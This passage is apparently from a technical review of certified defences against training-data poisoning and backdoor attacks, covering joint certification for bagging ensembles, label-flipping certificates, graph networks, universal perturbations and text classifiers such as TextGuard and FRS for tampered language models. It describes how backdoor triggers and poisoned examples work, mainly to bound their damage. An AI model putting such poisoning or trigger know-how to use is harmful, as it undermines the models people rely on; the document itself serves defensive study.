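The best batch size depends on how many base classifiers the attacker can reach. Chen and colleagues used an ensemble of 50 base classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested batches containing only predictions that individual certification couldn't protect. When the attacker could reach 5% of the base classifiers, batches of 75 did best and protected 17.6% of these predictions. Batches of 200 protected only 8.2%, presumably because the solver ran out of time. When the attacker could reach 40%, batches of 200 protected 2.0%, but batches of 100 or fewer protected none, because an attack that strong can break every prediction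 in a small batch.

### Hash bagging

Random sampling puts some training examples in more samples than others, so poisoning them can affect more base classifiers. Chen and colleagues trained 20 base classifiers to predict whether electricity prices would go up or down, each on 5% of the 35,312 training examples. A training example appears in one sample on average, but by chance a few should appear in six or more. Poisoning two of these may be enough to affect more than half of the base classifiers. Ordinary bagging had a jointly certified accuracy of 73.9% against one poisoned example and 0% against two.

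Hash bagging avoids these dangerous examples by replacing random sampling with a hash function, which assigns each training example to one of N ÷ K separate parts, where N is the number of training examples and K is the number each base classifier should learn from. To train more base classifiers than there are parts, developers use another hash function to divide the same training set differently. For each hash function, adding or removing an example then affects one base classifier, and modifying an example affects at most two.

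The integer program also becomes much smaller. The attacker chooses which of the G base classifiers to corrupt, within the limit for each hash function, instead of which of the N training examples to modify. This reduces the number of combinations from 2^N to 2^G, although Chen and colleagues describe even this version as NP-hard. On the electricity data, hash bagging had a jointly certified accuracy of 76.6% against two added or removed examples, compared with 0% for ordinary bagging. Without an attack, the two methods had about the same accuracy.

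With a single hash function and one base classifier for each part, hash bagging is the same as Levine and Feizi's method of dividing up the training set. Hash bagging gives developers more freedom to choose the size and number of samples, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the setup above gave the strongest certificates. When they added more base classifiers or gave each one more data, the samples began to overlap and the number of certified predictions fell.

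The next table gives certified accuracies for hash bagging on 10,000 test inputs from each of four datasets. Bank contains records from a bank's marketing campaign, labelled "yes" or "no", and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images in ten categories. The budget is the number of base classifiers the attacker can reach, which here equals the number of examples added or removed.

| Dataset and number of base classifiers | Budget | Individual | Joint, whole test set | Joint, in batches |
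|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 20 | 2 | 74.03% | 74.64% | not needed |
| Bank, 20 | 4 | 46.44% | 46.85% | not needed |
| Electricity, 20 | 2 | 76.21% | 76.63% | not needed |
| Electricity, 20 | 4 | 74.62% | 75.47% | not needed |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 5 | 86.35% | 87.19% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.27% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 59.85% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 48.48% | 51.13% |

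On Bank and Electricity, the solver found the exact answer for the whole test set within about 100 seconds. On the two image datasets it ran out of time, so splitting the test set into batches usually gave a higher bound, even though batching is looser in theory.

Joint certification adds at most about four percentage points here, far less than the 15 points for radius nearest neighbours, often because few correctly labelled inputs are left to certify. The Electricity ensemble labels 7,739 test inputs correctly without an attack, and 7,621 of these are individually certified at a budget of two. Joint certification adds 42 of the remaining 118, more than a third. On Bank, at a budget of four, 3,376 inputs remain, but joint certification adds only 41. The base classifiers there probably make their mistakes on the same inputs, so a single attack can cause nearly all the vulnerable inputs to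 be misclassified.

The budgets are also tiny compared with the training sets. Ten examples are 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. With 50 base classifiers, 26 added pictures can reach more than half of them and reduce certified accuracy to zero. Developers who expect more poison than that need more base classifiers, each trained on less data.

### When the attacker changes only labels

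Joint certification doesn't require a vote. Sabanayagam and colleagues derive both individual and joint certificates for a single neural network when an attacker can change training labels. Because they don't know in advance which predictions a changed label can affect, they include the training process in the integer program.

That would normally be hopeless, because the attacker's best choice depends on the result of training, and training is a complicated calculation of its own. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid the problem by considering infinitely wide neural networks. With a suitable training objective, such a network behaves exactly like a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. For two categories labelled +1 and −1, it computes a score for each test input t:

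score(t) = the sum over all training examples i of (label of i) × (weight of i) × (similarity of i and t)

The sign of the score is the prediction. A fixed list of equations and inequalities describes exactly which weights training will produce. The researchers add this list to the program as constraints, so that for any labels the attacker chooses, the program uses the weights that training on those labels would produce.

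For an individual certificate, the program finds the changed labels that push one test input's score furthest towards the opposite sign. If the score can't cross zero, the prediction is safe. For a joint certificate, the program has an extra yes-or-no variable for each test input, which records whether its prediction has changed, and it maximises the number of changed predictions. All the test inputs share the same changed labels and weights. With 20 labelled training examples and 50 test inputs, the joint program has 110 yes-or-no variables, and an individual one has 60.

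Both certificates are exact for an infinitely wide network, so the joint one gives the smallest number of predictions on those test inputs that can stay unchanged under attack. For real networks that are wide enough, this holds only approximately and with high probability.

In Sabanayagam and colleagues' tests on a two-category citation network, joint certification guarantees that 86.4% of the predictions of a standard design called GCN stay the same if the attacker changes one of the 20 training labels. The figure falls to 55.6% for two labels and 46.8% for three, then nearly stops falling. For two other designs, SGC and APPNP, a second changed label lowers the figure by 25.6 and 27.2 percentage points, while a fifth lowers it by only 0.8.

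Sabanayagam and colleagues say the cause of this plateau is unclear. One possible explanation is that changing a few labels is enough to make the classifier put every paper in the same category, which changes only about half of its predictions. To change the other half, the attacker would have to make the classifier swap the two categories, which would take many more changed labels.

The individual and joint figures are not strictly comparable, because Sabanayagam and colleagues certified all the unlabelled papers individually but only a random sample of 50 jointly. The smaller sample probably makes joint certification look slightly worse than it is. A random sample is like one batch from a larger test set, and bounds computed in batches are on average no higher than the bound for the whole set.

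They also describe trying every set of changed labels as infeasible beyond one or two changes. That seems too pessimistic for their two-category tests, because there are only 6,196 ways to change up to four of 20 labels, and training a support vector machine on 20 examples takes very little time. It should therefore be possible to check the published figures independently. The integer program becomes necessary with more labels or categories, but its running time can also grow exponentially. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the program's practical limit at a few hundred training examples and offers a much faster method, but that method certifies each prediction separately.

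## Where else must one attack serve many predictions?

An attacker who changes only test inputs can usually alter each one differently, so certifying the predictions jointly gives no better result than certifying them one by one. But sometimes a classifier produces many labels from one shared input, or an attacker has to add the same change to every input. Certifying the predictions one by one is then too pessimistic, as it is for backdoor attacks.

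### Many labels from one graph

CiteSeer is a network of 2,110 scientific papers in six categories, connected by 3,668 citation links. Each paper has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a certain word occurs in it. A graph neural network takes the whole citation network as input and assigns a category to every paper. An attacker may delete attributes, but all the predicted categories then come from the same altered network. Individual certification instead assumes that the attacker can alter the network differently for each paper.

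*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) presented the first certificate for an attacker who must use one altered network for all predictions. It relies on locality, because with a two-layer classifier, a paper's predicted label depends only on that paper and others at most two links away, so changes elsewhere don't affect it.

For each paper n, an existing method supplies p_n, the smallest number of changed attributes at which it can no longer guarantee the label. The attacker then has to divide a budget of r changes among the papers:

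```
choose    b_k = the number of changes to paper k
          t_n = 1 if the label of paper n counts as lost, 0 if not
maximise  the sum of all t_n
such that for every n, the changes within two links of n
              add up to at least p_n × t_n
          the sum of all b_k is at most r
```

Subtracting the maximum from the number of papers gives the number of labels that must stay the same, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a network consists of three separate groups of ten papers, every paper is within two links of the rest of its group, and every label withstands four changes. With a budget of five changes, the attacker can alter any label, so individual certification guarantees none. But five changes are enough to alter labels in only one group, so joint certification guarantees the other 20 labels. It guarantees ten labels at a budget of ten changes and none at fifteen.

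On CiteSeer, the average number of deleted attributes that the method could certify rose from 7 to 351. The budget covers the whole network, so 351 deletions amount to one for every six papers, and the average doesn't mean that a typical label withstands 351 deletions near its own paper. The average weights each budget by the share of labels guaranteed at that budget and then divides by the sum of those shares, so a certificate that guaranteed half as many labels at every budget would get the same average.

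A result for Cora-ML, a similar network of 2,810 papers, is easier to interpret. Individual certification guarantees at least half of the labels against up to six deleted attributes, and joint certification guarantees at least half against up to 39.

The program can also include limits that the individual certificates lack. If the attacker controls only a few papers and can delete at most 16 links at each, the guaranteed share eventually stops falling as the total budget grows, because the attacker cannot affect papers too far from the controlled ones.

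Locality doesn't help against an attacker who can add links, because a new link can bring any two papers close together. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* covers the case where the attacker adds new papers, each with a limited number of links. The classifier uses randomized smoothing, but it deletes papers and links at random instead of adding noise, so an added paper often doesn't influence its targets.

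On CiteSeer, with one choice of deletion rates, individual certification guarantees all the tested labels against 20 added papers but none against 50, because all 50 could link to the same target. Joint certification guarantees 93% of the labels against 50 added papers, because each can have at most four links, which limits them to 200 links across all targets.

Against 20 added papers, however, joint certification guarantees only 97%, while individual certification guarantees 100%. An exact joint bound could not be lower than the individual one, but the exact program was too slow to solve. The researchers instead used a relaxed version that lets the attacker add fractions of a link, which overstates the damage.

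### When every label depends on the whole input

Many classifiers are only loosely local. A program that labels every pixel of a photograph, for example, may rely mostly on nearby pixels but still use distant ones a little. In their later work on localized randomized smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues give a general method for such cases. For each prediction, researchers find a set of altered inputs that provably leave it unchanged. They then look for the permitted input that lies outside as many of these sets as possible. The joint bound is the number of predictions whose sets still contain that input.

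Most certificates give only a radius for each prediction. Every set is then a ball around the original input, and the joint bound equals the simple count. The joint bound can improve on that count only if the sets have different shapes that reflect where each prediction is sensitive.

Schuchardt and colleagues obtain such shapes by changing how they add noise. Ordinary randomized smoothing adds equally strong noise everywhere, while the localized version adds weak noise near the pixels it is labelling and stronger noise further away. A change then counts against a prediction with weight 1/s², where s is the noise level at the location of the change.

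Suppose L and R are the sums of squared pixel changes in the left and right halves of a photograph. A label on the left is safe while L + 0.1R < 1, and a label on the right is safe while 0.1L + R < 1. With a budget of L + R ≤ 1.5, an attacker can break either label but not both, because breaking both requires 1.1 × (L + R) ≥ 2, which means a budget of at least 1.82. If both certificates were balls of the form L + R < 1, a budget of 1 would break both.

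On 100 photographs, counting the localized certificates one by one guaranteed no pixel labels beyond a radius of 0.45. Solving for one shared change raised that limit to 1.15. But the method divides each photograph into 15 regions and needs separate noisy copies for each. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave ordinary smoothing 15 times as many copies to compensate, ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range. On the citation network CiteSeer, with the same total number of copies, the localized method gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than ordinary smoothing. Labels in a citation network probably depend more on their immediate surroundings than pixel labels do.

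*PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies the same idea to photographs with several labels, such as "dog" and "bicycle", when an attacker may cover one small patch. The defence records which patch locations could make each label wrong. Since the patch can be in only one place, labels that share no vulnerable location can't all fail together.

### The condition for any gain

In all these settings, joint certification can help only if some predictions are vulnerable to different attacks and the budget is too small to combine those attacks. In a voting ensemble, the attacks differ because of mistakes on different texts, while in a citation network they differ because labels depend on different neighbourhoods.

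### One change added to every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image, for example by putting a translucent sticker on a camera lens. The budget ε, often given as a number out of 255, limits how much the pattern may change any pixel. A backdoor trigger that is a faint pattern is also a universal perturbation, but one that the attacker has trained the model to respond to.

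Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, certify a finished neural network against all such patterns. For image i and wrong label j, the margin is the network's score for the right label minus its score for j. The network classifies the image correctly if every margin is positive. Existing software can replace the network's complicated response with a simpler lower bound that holds for every permitted pattern δ:

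margin(i, j) ≥ a_ij · δ + b_ij

Here b_ij is a number, a_ij is a list with one number per pixel, and the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and summing the results. An integer program then searches for the single δ that leaves the fewest images with all their lower bounds above zero. The program stays manageable because the number of yes-or-no choices depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of the network.

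For example, take two images, each with only one possible wrong label, and let δ be a change to a single pixel, between −1 and 1. The margins are at least 1 + 2δ for the first image and 1 − 2δ for the second. Darkening the pixel enough can cause the first image to be misclassified, and brightening it enough can do the same to the second, so the individual bound is 0. The joint bound is 1/2 because no single value of δ can cause both images to be misclassified.

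The next table shows the results for three ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, averaged over three runs with 100 images each. Each cell gives the individual bound, then the joint one.

| Largest change per pixel | Small network | Four-layer network | Big network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 94.0%, 95.0% | 93.3%, 95.3% | 41.7%, 45.3% |
| 6/255 | 80.7%, 86.3% | 69.0%, 78.7% | 6.7%, 8.7% |
| 8/255 | 52.3%, 63.3% | 40.7%, 52.0% | 0%, 0% |

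The gain reaches about 11 percentage points for the two smaller networks. The simplified lower bounds tend to get looser as networks grow, so the big network's low figures don't show that it is easier to attack.

Zeng and colleagues compute these lower bounds for each image separately and connect the images only through the shared δ. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, compute the bounds for several images together. Their software replaces each unit's bent response with straight lines, and many different slopes give a valid bound. They choose slopes that make the bounds tight where this helps to rule out a common attack. On one MNIST network, individual certification and Zeng and colleagues' method both guarantee 69.0%, while Banerjee and Singh's method guarantees 85.5%.

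Analyzing each image more carefully can also help more than analyzing the images jointly. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, compare several methods on samples of 50 correctly classified images, with the same time limit for each. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Zeng and colleagues' joint method guarantees 45.4%. A stronger individual method, which splits the analysis into cases where a unit is on or off, guarantees 62.2%. Adding joint reasoning to this case-splitting raises the figure to 65.4%. Across nine networks, the combination beats the best earlier method by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points. Much of the gain that Zeng and colleagues measured may therefore reflect the weakness of the individual method they started from. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still calls case-splitting "much underexplored"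 for guarantees that connect several inputs.

These certificates describe a finished network, so they hold no matter how the attacker planted the backdoor or how much training data they poisoned, as long as the trigger fits within ε. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of an MNIST training set with a faint trigger that changed pixels by at most 5/255. The network's certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached 5/255, while a clean network's did not, so the drop was a useful warning.

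When the trigger was a bright patch, backdoored and clean networks had similar certified accuracies. A budget large enough to allow the patch would also let an attacker turn every image white, so no useful guarantee is possible with such a budget. TextGuard avoids this problem by limiting the number of words in the trigger rather than how conspicuous they are.

### From the test images to new ones

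A joint bound covers only the inputs that researchers certified together, but developers also want to know about future inputs. Zeng and colleagues prove that the bound carries over if the certified images are a random sample of the images the network will encounter. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy on new images, under any permitted pattern δ, is at least

joint bound on the sample − t

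where, for a sample of n images, t is the solution of

(1 + 4t) × ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ ξ)

The margin t doesn't depend on how many patterns an attacker can choose from. Let δ\* be the pattern that does the most damage across all future images. The integer program searches for the worst pattern on the sample, so the joint bound can't be higher than the share of sampled images certified under δ\*. Sampling error can therefore make the bound too optimistic only if the sample happens to be unusually resistant to δ\*. So t only has to account for chance error on one fixed pattern, as in an opinion poll with one question.

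At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. The four-layer network's joint bound of 78.7% at 6/255 therefore guarantees only about 67% on new images. With 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues obtain a guarantee of 84.73%, so the joint bound on that sample must have been about 88%. Part of the increase probably comes from the larger sample, because it is harder to find one pattern that breaks many images when there are more of them. Banerjee and Singh certify only 20 MNIST images at a time, and t for a single sample of that size is about 28 points.

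The same argument works for voting ensembles, with a set of corrupted groups in place of δ. TextGuard's joint bound of 64.17% on HSOL comes from 1,242 harmless posts, which gives a margin of about 3 points. If those posts are a random sample, then with 90% confidence the ensemble will correctly label at least 61% of new harmless posts under any clean-label attack with a one-word trigger.

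## How far below the true worst case does the joint bound remain?

Nobody can compute the true worst case for an ensemble like TextGuard, so the exact gap between it and the joint bound is unknown. Attacks do much less damage in tests than the joint bound allows, but this could be because the bound is too low or the attacks are too weak. Researchers can still identify where the proof is more pessimistic than necessary, and recent work on a related defence shows how much one pessimistic assumption can lower a bound.

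### What the proof still concedes

Joint certification no longer lets the attacker corrupt different groups for different texts, but it still assumes that one trigger word gives the attacker full control of a base classifier. In practice, the classifier has to learn the trigger from poisoned examples, and other words may outweigh it. A base classifier given the fragment "boring cf dreadful" might still vote "negative", especially if the attacker poisoned only a few texts.

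The proof also assumes that a corrupted base classifier can vote for whichever label does the most harm on each text. This makes no difference when there are two labels and only texts outside the target class count, because the target label is then the only wrong answer, but it can matter with more labels. Suppose five base classifiers sort news by topic, and "sports" wins ties. One sports article gets three votes for "sports" and two for "world", and another gets three for "sports" and two for "business". If the trigger falls into a group whose classifier voted "sports" on both, joint certification counts both articles as lost. But if the backdoor's only target label is "world", the second article gets two votes for "sports", two for "business" and one for "world", so "sports" still wins.

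Researchers could repeat the calculation for each target label and take the lowest result. The proof would then have to assume that a corrupted base classifier switches only to the target label, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network trained on tampered data.

### Why the votes alone can't give a better bound

If researchers know only how each base classifier votes without a trigger, the joint bound is the best possible. A training algorithm could have a hidden flaw that appears only when the training data contains certain rare words from the set of groups for which the fewest texts survive. The resulting base classifier would then cast the most harmful vote on every text that contains one of those words. Without a trigger, this algorithm would produce exactly the recorded votes, but under attack, accuracy would fall exactly to the joint bound. Researchers can't rule out such an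 algorithm from the votes alone, so no valid method that uses only the votes can certify higher accuracy.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* calls an individual certificate "tight" in a similar sense, given only the share of votes for each of the two leading labels. A tight bound can still be far below the worst-case accuracy of a real ensemble, whose training algorithm has no such flaw. To certify more for the same ensemble, researchers need to know something about how its base classifiers learn or respond to changed inputs.

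### Counting the changes each base classifier withstands

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses such knowledge against attackers who change training labels. The usual certificate for a partitioned training set assumes that one changed label is enough to control a base classifier. The paper's method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to make each base classifier vote for each rival label. It then finds the fewest label changes that would alter the outcome of the vote.

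Suppose five base classifiers decide whether a handwritten digit is a one or a seven:

| Base classifier | Vote | Changed labels needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven | 3 |
| 2 | Seven | 5 |
| 3 | Seven | 8 |
| 4 | Seven | 10 |
| 5 | One | Already votes for the rival |

"Seven" wins four to one, so the attacker has to reverse two votes. The usual formula certifies the prediction against one changed label. EnsembleCert adds up the label changes needed to reverse the two easiest votes, 3 and 5, for a total of eight, so it certifies the prediction against seven changed labels.

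With more than two classes, the attack that needs the fewest label changes may move votes to a third class instead of the runner-up. Suppose the winner leads the runner-up by four votes to two, and the runner-up wins ties. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up would change the result, but might require changing ten training labels. If each base classifier that votes for the winner would switch to a third class after two label changes, the attacker can move two votes there with four changes. All three classes then have two votes, and the runner-up wins. EnsembleCert accounts for such attacks, and its search time grows only with the square of the number of base classifiers.

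The paper calculates the costs using Sabanayagam and colleagues' formula for very wide neural networks, in which each training example contributes to a test input's score. Changing labels normally also changes the weights of these contributions. But with strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely training fits individual examples, all the weights are equal whatever the labels are.

Changing a label then reverses the sign of that example's contribution. Suppose five training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2 towards the predicted label, for a total of 11. Changing the first example's label lowers the total to 1, and changing the second's as well lowers it to −7, which reverses the prediction. An attacker therefore needs to change at least two labels. When there are only two possible labels, changing those with the largest contributions first always gives the exact minimum.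 With more possible labels, the minimum number of changes needed to force a particular vote is hard to compute exactly, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds, which nearly coincided in the experiments.

The usual assumption is extremely pessimistic for small ensembles. With 12 base classifiers on MNIST, the usual formula can certify against at most six changed labels, but EnsembleCert certified against a median of 356. As the number of base classifiers grows, each one learns from fewer examples and a single changed label is more likely to control its prediction, so the two certificates converge. With 1,200 base classifiers on MNIST, EnsembleCert's median was only 82.

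Dividing up the training data may itself make a classifier easier to attack. In telling ones from sevens, a single network trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at the point where the best ensemble had reached zero. On CIFAR-10, a single network kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles certified nothing beyond 500.

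These results depend on base classifiers whose predictions don't change easily when a few labels are changed. With weak regularisation, EnsembleCert improved little on the usual formula. As in Sabanayagam and colleagues' work, the costs are only approximate for real networks. The attacker can change only labels, so the certificates don't cover triggers.

### Certificates that cover the trigger as well

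*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) divides the training set by example, so the trigger still reaches every base classifier. It therefore runs verification software for evasion attacks on each one. If the software proves that no permitted change to the input can alter a vote, the vote counts as certified. Otherwise, *PECAN* assumes the attacker controls it. Suppose the winner has eight certified votes, its only rival has one, and one vote is uncertified. If the winner wins ties, the prediction withstands (8 − 1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 3 added or removed training examples.

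The printed formula is unsafe when there are more than two labels, because it compares the winner only with the rival that has the most votes overall. A safe calculation has to check every rival. Suppose the winner has eight certified votes, the runner-up has three uncertified votes, and a third label has two certified votes. The formula gives (8 − 0 − 3) ÷ 2, which rounds down to 2. But an attacker who corrupts two of the winner's base classifiers and controls the three uncertified votes can give the third label seven votes, leaving the winner with six.

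Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN on malware detection, which has only two labels. The attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set and used a trigger of up to three features. Without a defence, 66.4% of the malware carrying the trigger passed as harmless. PECAN certified 1.2% as harmless, correctly identified 21.4% and abstained on the other 77.4%. When the researchers ignored the certificates and used the plain majority vote, 25.5% passed as harmless.

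Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature-partitioning method did better against this fixed trigger, correctly identifying and certifying 34.3% of the malware. When the attacker used three different triggers, that share fell to 13.1%, compared with 27.0% for PECAN.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) had earlier combined bagging with randomized smoothing. It randomly changes some feature values in each base classifier's training sample and in the test input. The attacker can poison a limited number of training examples and change only a few features in each one and in the test input. On the task of telling zeros from ones, certified accuracy was 91.9% when the attacker could poison 3% of the training set and change one feature per image. On CIFAR-10 with all ten categories, BagFlip could certify almost nothing against backdoors.

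### Four budgets instead of one

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* generalises BagFlip by giving the attacker four separate budgets: the number of poisoned examples, how far each one's features may move, how far its label may change, and how far the test input may move. The attacker can alter training examples but can't add or remove any. For each input, researchers can work out which combinations of budgets leave the prediction unchanged.

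The method relies on f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. If clean and poisoned data have similar distributions after noise is added, a base classifier can't behave very differently on them.

Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the training images, and each base classifier learns from 100 images drawn at random. About 63% of these samples contain at least one poisoned image. If a certificate treats all of their votes as controlled by the attacker, the attacker has a majority and no prediction can be certified. Suppose instead that the attacker can move each poisoned image by a distance of at most 0.5, and the developers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel. The framework's formula then limits the change in a label's expected vote share to 38 percentage points for a sample with one poisoned image and 52 points for a sample with two.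 Averaged over all samples, including the clean ones, the limit is 29 points. The winning label can lose at most 29 points and a rival can gain at most 29, so a lead of more than 58 points is safe.

If a trigger can also move the test image by 0.5, the limit rises to 50 points, and even a unanimous vote isn't guaranteed to survive. This calculation uses only the simplest f-divergence. The full method combines many and can certify smaller leads.

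In a clean-label backdoor test with ones and sevens, the attacker could move training and test images by a distance of up to 1. Certified accuracy was still above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise but trains on the full dataset had no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Limiting how far images can move helps only when the limit is small. In tests on MNIST without a trigger, the certificate for a distance of 2 was almost the same as the one for unlimited changes. Adding noise to labels helped only on tasks with two categories. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each MNIST ensemble needed 10,000 base classifiers.

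The framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly and makes the same unnecessarily pessimistic assumption, that a base classifier can use information about which training examples are in its random sample. Real base classifiers don't use this information, so they may be more robust than the certificates indicate.

### Could joint certification use these gains?

All four methods certify one input at a time. PECAN would be the easiest to certify jointly, because researchers already know which votes a trigger might change on each input. For every set of parts the attacker could poison, they would count the inputs that are still classified correctly even if the attacker also controls all the votes a trigger might change.

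For EnsembleCert, researchers would divide the attacker's label changes among the parts of the training set. They would count a vote as lost on an input once the number of changes in that part reached the cost for that input. Suppose three base classifiers label two inputs correctly, each by two votes to one:

| Base classifier | Changes needed on input 1 | Changes needed on input 2 |
|---|---|---|
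| 1 | 4 | Already wrong |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Already wrong | 4 |

With a budget of five changed labels, EnsembleCert can't certify either input, because four changes are enough to break each one. Joint certification from the votes alone can't guarantee any correct predictions either, since it assumes that five changes can corrupt all three base classifiers. But breaking both inputs takes at least eight changes, so the combined method would guarantee that at least one stays correct, a bound of 50%, while each method alone gives 0%.

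An integer program similar to the one for bagging could find the worst way to divide the changes. Its bound would still be pessimistic, because two inputs might require changes to different labels in the same part. Removing this slack would require separate choices for every training label, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of them. Chen and colleagues' solver ran out of time on a much smaller problem with 50 base classifiers.

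Joint certification would add nothing to BagFlip or the four-budget framework in their current form. Their certificates depend on how many training examples the attacker poisons, not on which ones, so an attack of the maximum size counts against every vulnerable input at once. The same is true when researchers know only a radius for each prediction.

TextGuard would need a limit on the number of poisoned texts as well as on the trigger size. Without one, an attacker could put "cf" into every training text with the target label, and the assumption of full control might be close to the truth. With such a limit, researchers could try to calculate how many poisoned texts each base classifier withstands on each test text. The joint calculation would hardly change. The algorithm would check the same sets of groups as before, but keep a corrupted group's vote if its base classifier could withstand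 the permitted number of poisoned texts. Each classifier would have to withstand the full number, because one poisoned text can contain all the trigger words and so reach every corrupted group.

Calculating those numbers is the hard part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes efficient certificates for base classifiers under clean-label attacks as an open challenge, and TextGuard's base classifiers are large language models adapted to the task. Even checking only changes to the test input can be slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 42 minutes to certify one small photograph with 100 image networks.

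## What must be known before trusting or comparing two figures?

Two papers can report the same certified accuracy of 50% but guarantee different things. One figure may cover any one-word trigger, while the other covers ten extra training examples or a sentence with a tenth of its words changed. Before comparing them, a reader needs to know what the attacker may do, how the researchers computed each bound and which classifier it applies to.

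### Words, percentages and poisoned examples

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* compares its own method, FRS, with TextGuard. FRS is meant for developers who download a language model that someone has already tampered with. It makes 20 slightly perturbed copies of the model, gives each a randomly altered version of the input and takes a majority vote. In FRS, the attacker's budget is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) they may insert, delete, replace or swap with a neighbour.

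This budget can't be converted into TextGuard's. Inserting "cf" five times into a 19-word review adds 26% to its length, but the trigger size is still 1. Reversing the whole review requires many edits but adds no trigger words, because TextGuard sorts the words. Deleting "not" changes 5% of the review, but TextGuard's proof doesn't cover deletions.

A percentage budget also allows more edits in longer texts. A 10% budget permits three edits in an average AG's News article, one in an average SST-2 sentence and none in a nine-word sentence. A shared two-word trigger is therefore within the budget for some texts and over it for others, which makes percentages awkward for joint certification.

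The paper nevertheless reports certified accuracies for both methods at budgets of 10% to 50%, without explaining how it turned trigger words into percentages. It also reports the largest share of changed tokens that any test text withstands while keeping its correct label. The two sets of results contradict each other:

| Dataset and method | Largest share any text withstands | Certified accuracy at 50% |
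|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextGuard | 43.2% | 41.3% |
| SST-2, FRS | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| OffensEval (offensive posts), TextGuard | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| OffensEval, FRS | 53.8% | 57.9% |
| AG's News, TextGuard | 37.9% | 41.9% |
| AG's News, FRS | 42.4% | 51.3% |

If no text withstands more than 43.2%, certified accuracy at 50% must be zero. The same holds for every row except FRS on OffensEval.

TextGuard's 41.3% on SST-2 is hard to believe for another reason. The paper used 20 base models for each method. With 20 groups, individual certification against nine trigger words, half of an average sentence, requires at least 19 correct votes. Each base classifier would receive about one word of the sentence, and some would receive none. With only three groups, Pei and colleagues certified at most 39.0% against a single trigger word in their mixed-label tests on SST-2. These figures can't establish that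 FRS is the better defence against tampered models, though it may well be.

### Comparing a joint bound with an individual one

The TextGuard paper compares TextGuard with two older defences. TextGuard's figures come from joint certification, but the paper describes no joint method for the other two, so their figures are presumably individual bounds. This difference favours TextGuard but doesn't determine the ranking.

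With three groups and a one-word trigger, individual certification counts only the texts that all three base classifiers get right. Joint certification can add at most a third of the texts with two correct votes. A joint bound of 62.3% on HSOL therefore implies an individual bound of at least 43.5%, while the best competing method, Deep Partition Aggregation, has 12.4%. Even 12.4% seems too high, because under Levine and Feizi's rule of two corrupted parts for each changed example, 58 poisoned posts could corrupt 116 of the 200 parts, and the bound would be zero.

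By the same calculation, TextGuard's individual bound is at least 63.8% on AG's News and 8.6% on SST-2, where both rivals have zero. TextGuard would still come first, but its lead on SST-2 could be much smaller than the published 39 points. Joint certification might also raise the rivals' figures, but nobody can calculate by how much without their votes.

The nearest-neighbour paper by Jia and colleagues makes a similar comparison. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples, the jointly certified accuracy of radius nearest neighbours is 22.9 points above bagging's individually certified accuracy. Joint certification accounts for 15.1 of those points, so the lead is 7.8 points when both methods are certified individually. Chen and colleagues later showed that joint certification can also raise the certified accuracy of ordinary bagging. In one of their tests with 50 base classifiers, it raised the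 number of certified correct predictions from 2,621 to 3,335 out of 10,000. If bagging gained a similar seven points on MNIST, radius nearest neighbours would lead by about 16 points.

Jia and colleagues also report that k nearest neighbours, which they could certify only individually, beats both bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation, so their ranking doesn't depend on joint certification alone.

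The three papers also set up their comparisons differently. Jia and colleagues adjusted each method until all had similar accuracy without an attack. Pei and colleagues tuned the number of base classifiers separately for each method. The FRS paper gave both methods the same number of base models, which puts TextGuard at a disadvantage because each extra group leaves its base classifiers with fewer words, while an extra copy in FRS still receives the whole sentence.

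### Which labels did the attacker change?

Pei and colleagues write that TextGuard's effectiveness "remains intact regardless of how the poisoned samples are selected". This is correct for clean-label attacks but not for mixed-label attacks, where the accuracy that the proof starts from depends on which labels are wrong.

The published mixed-label figures are for a weak attacker, because Pei and colleagues chose the posts to relabel as "toxic" at random. If the HSOL training set is about half toxic, like the test set, roughly half of the chosen posts already had that label. At a 10% poisoning rate, only about 5% of the labels would then have changed.

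An attacker who picked only harmless posts would change twice as many labels with the same budget. The result should resemble Pei and colleagues' own test at a 20% poisoning rate:

| Trigger size | Published at 10% | Published at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 35.4% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 21.4% |
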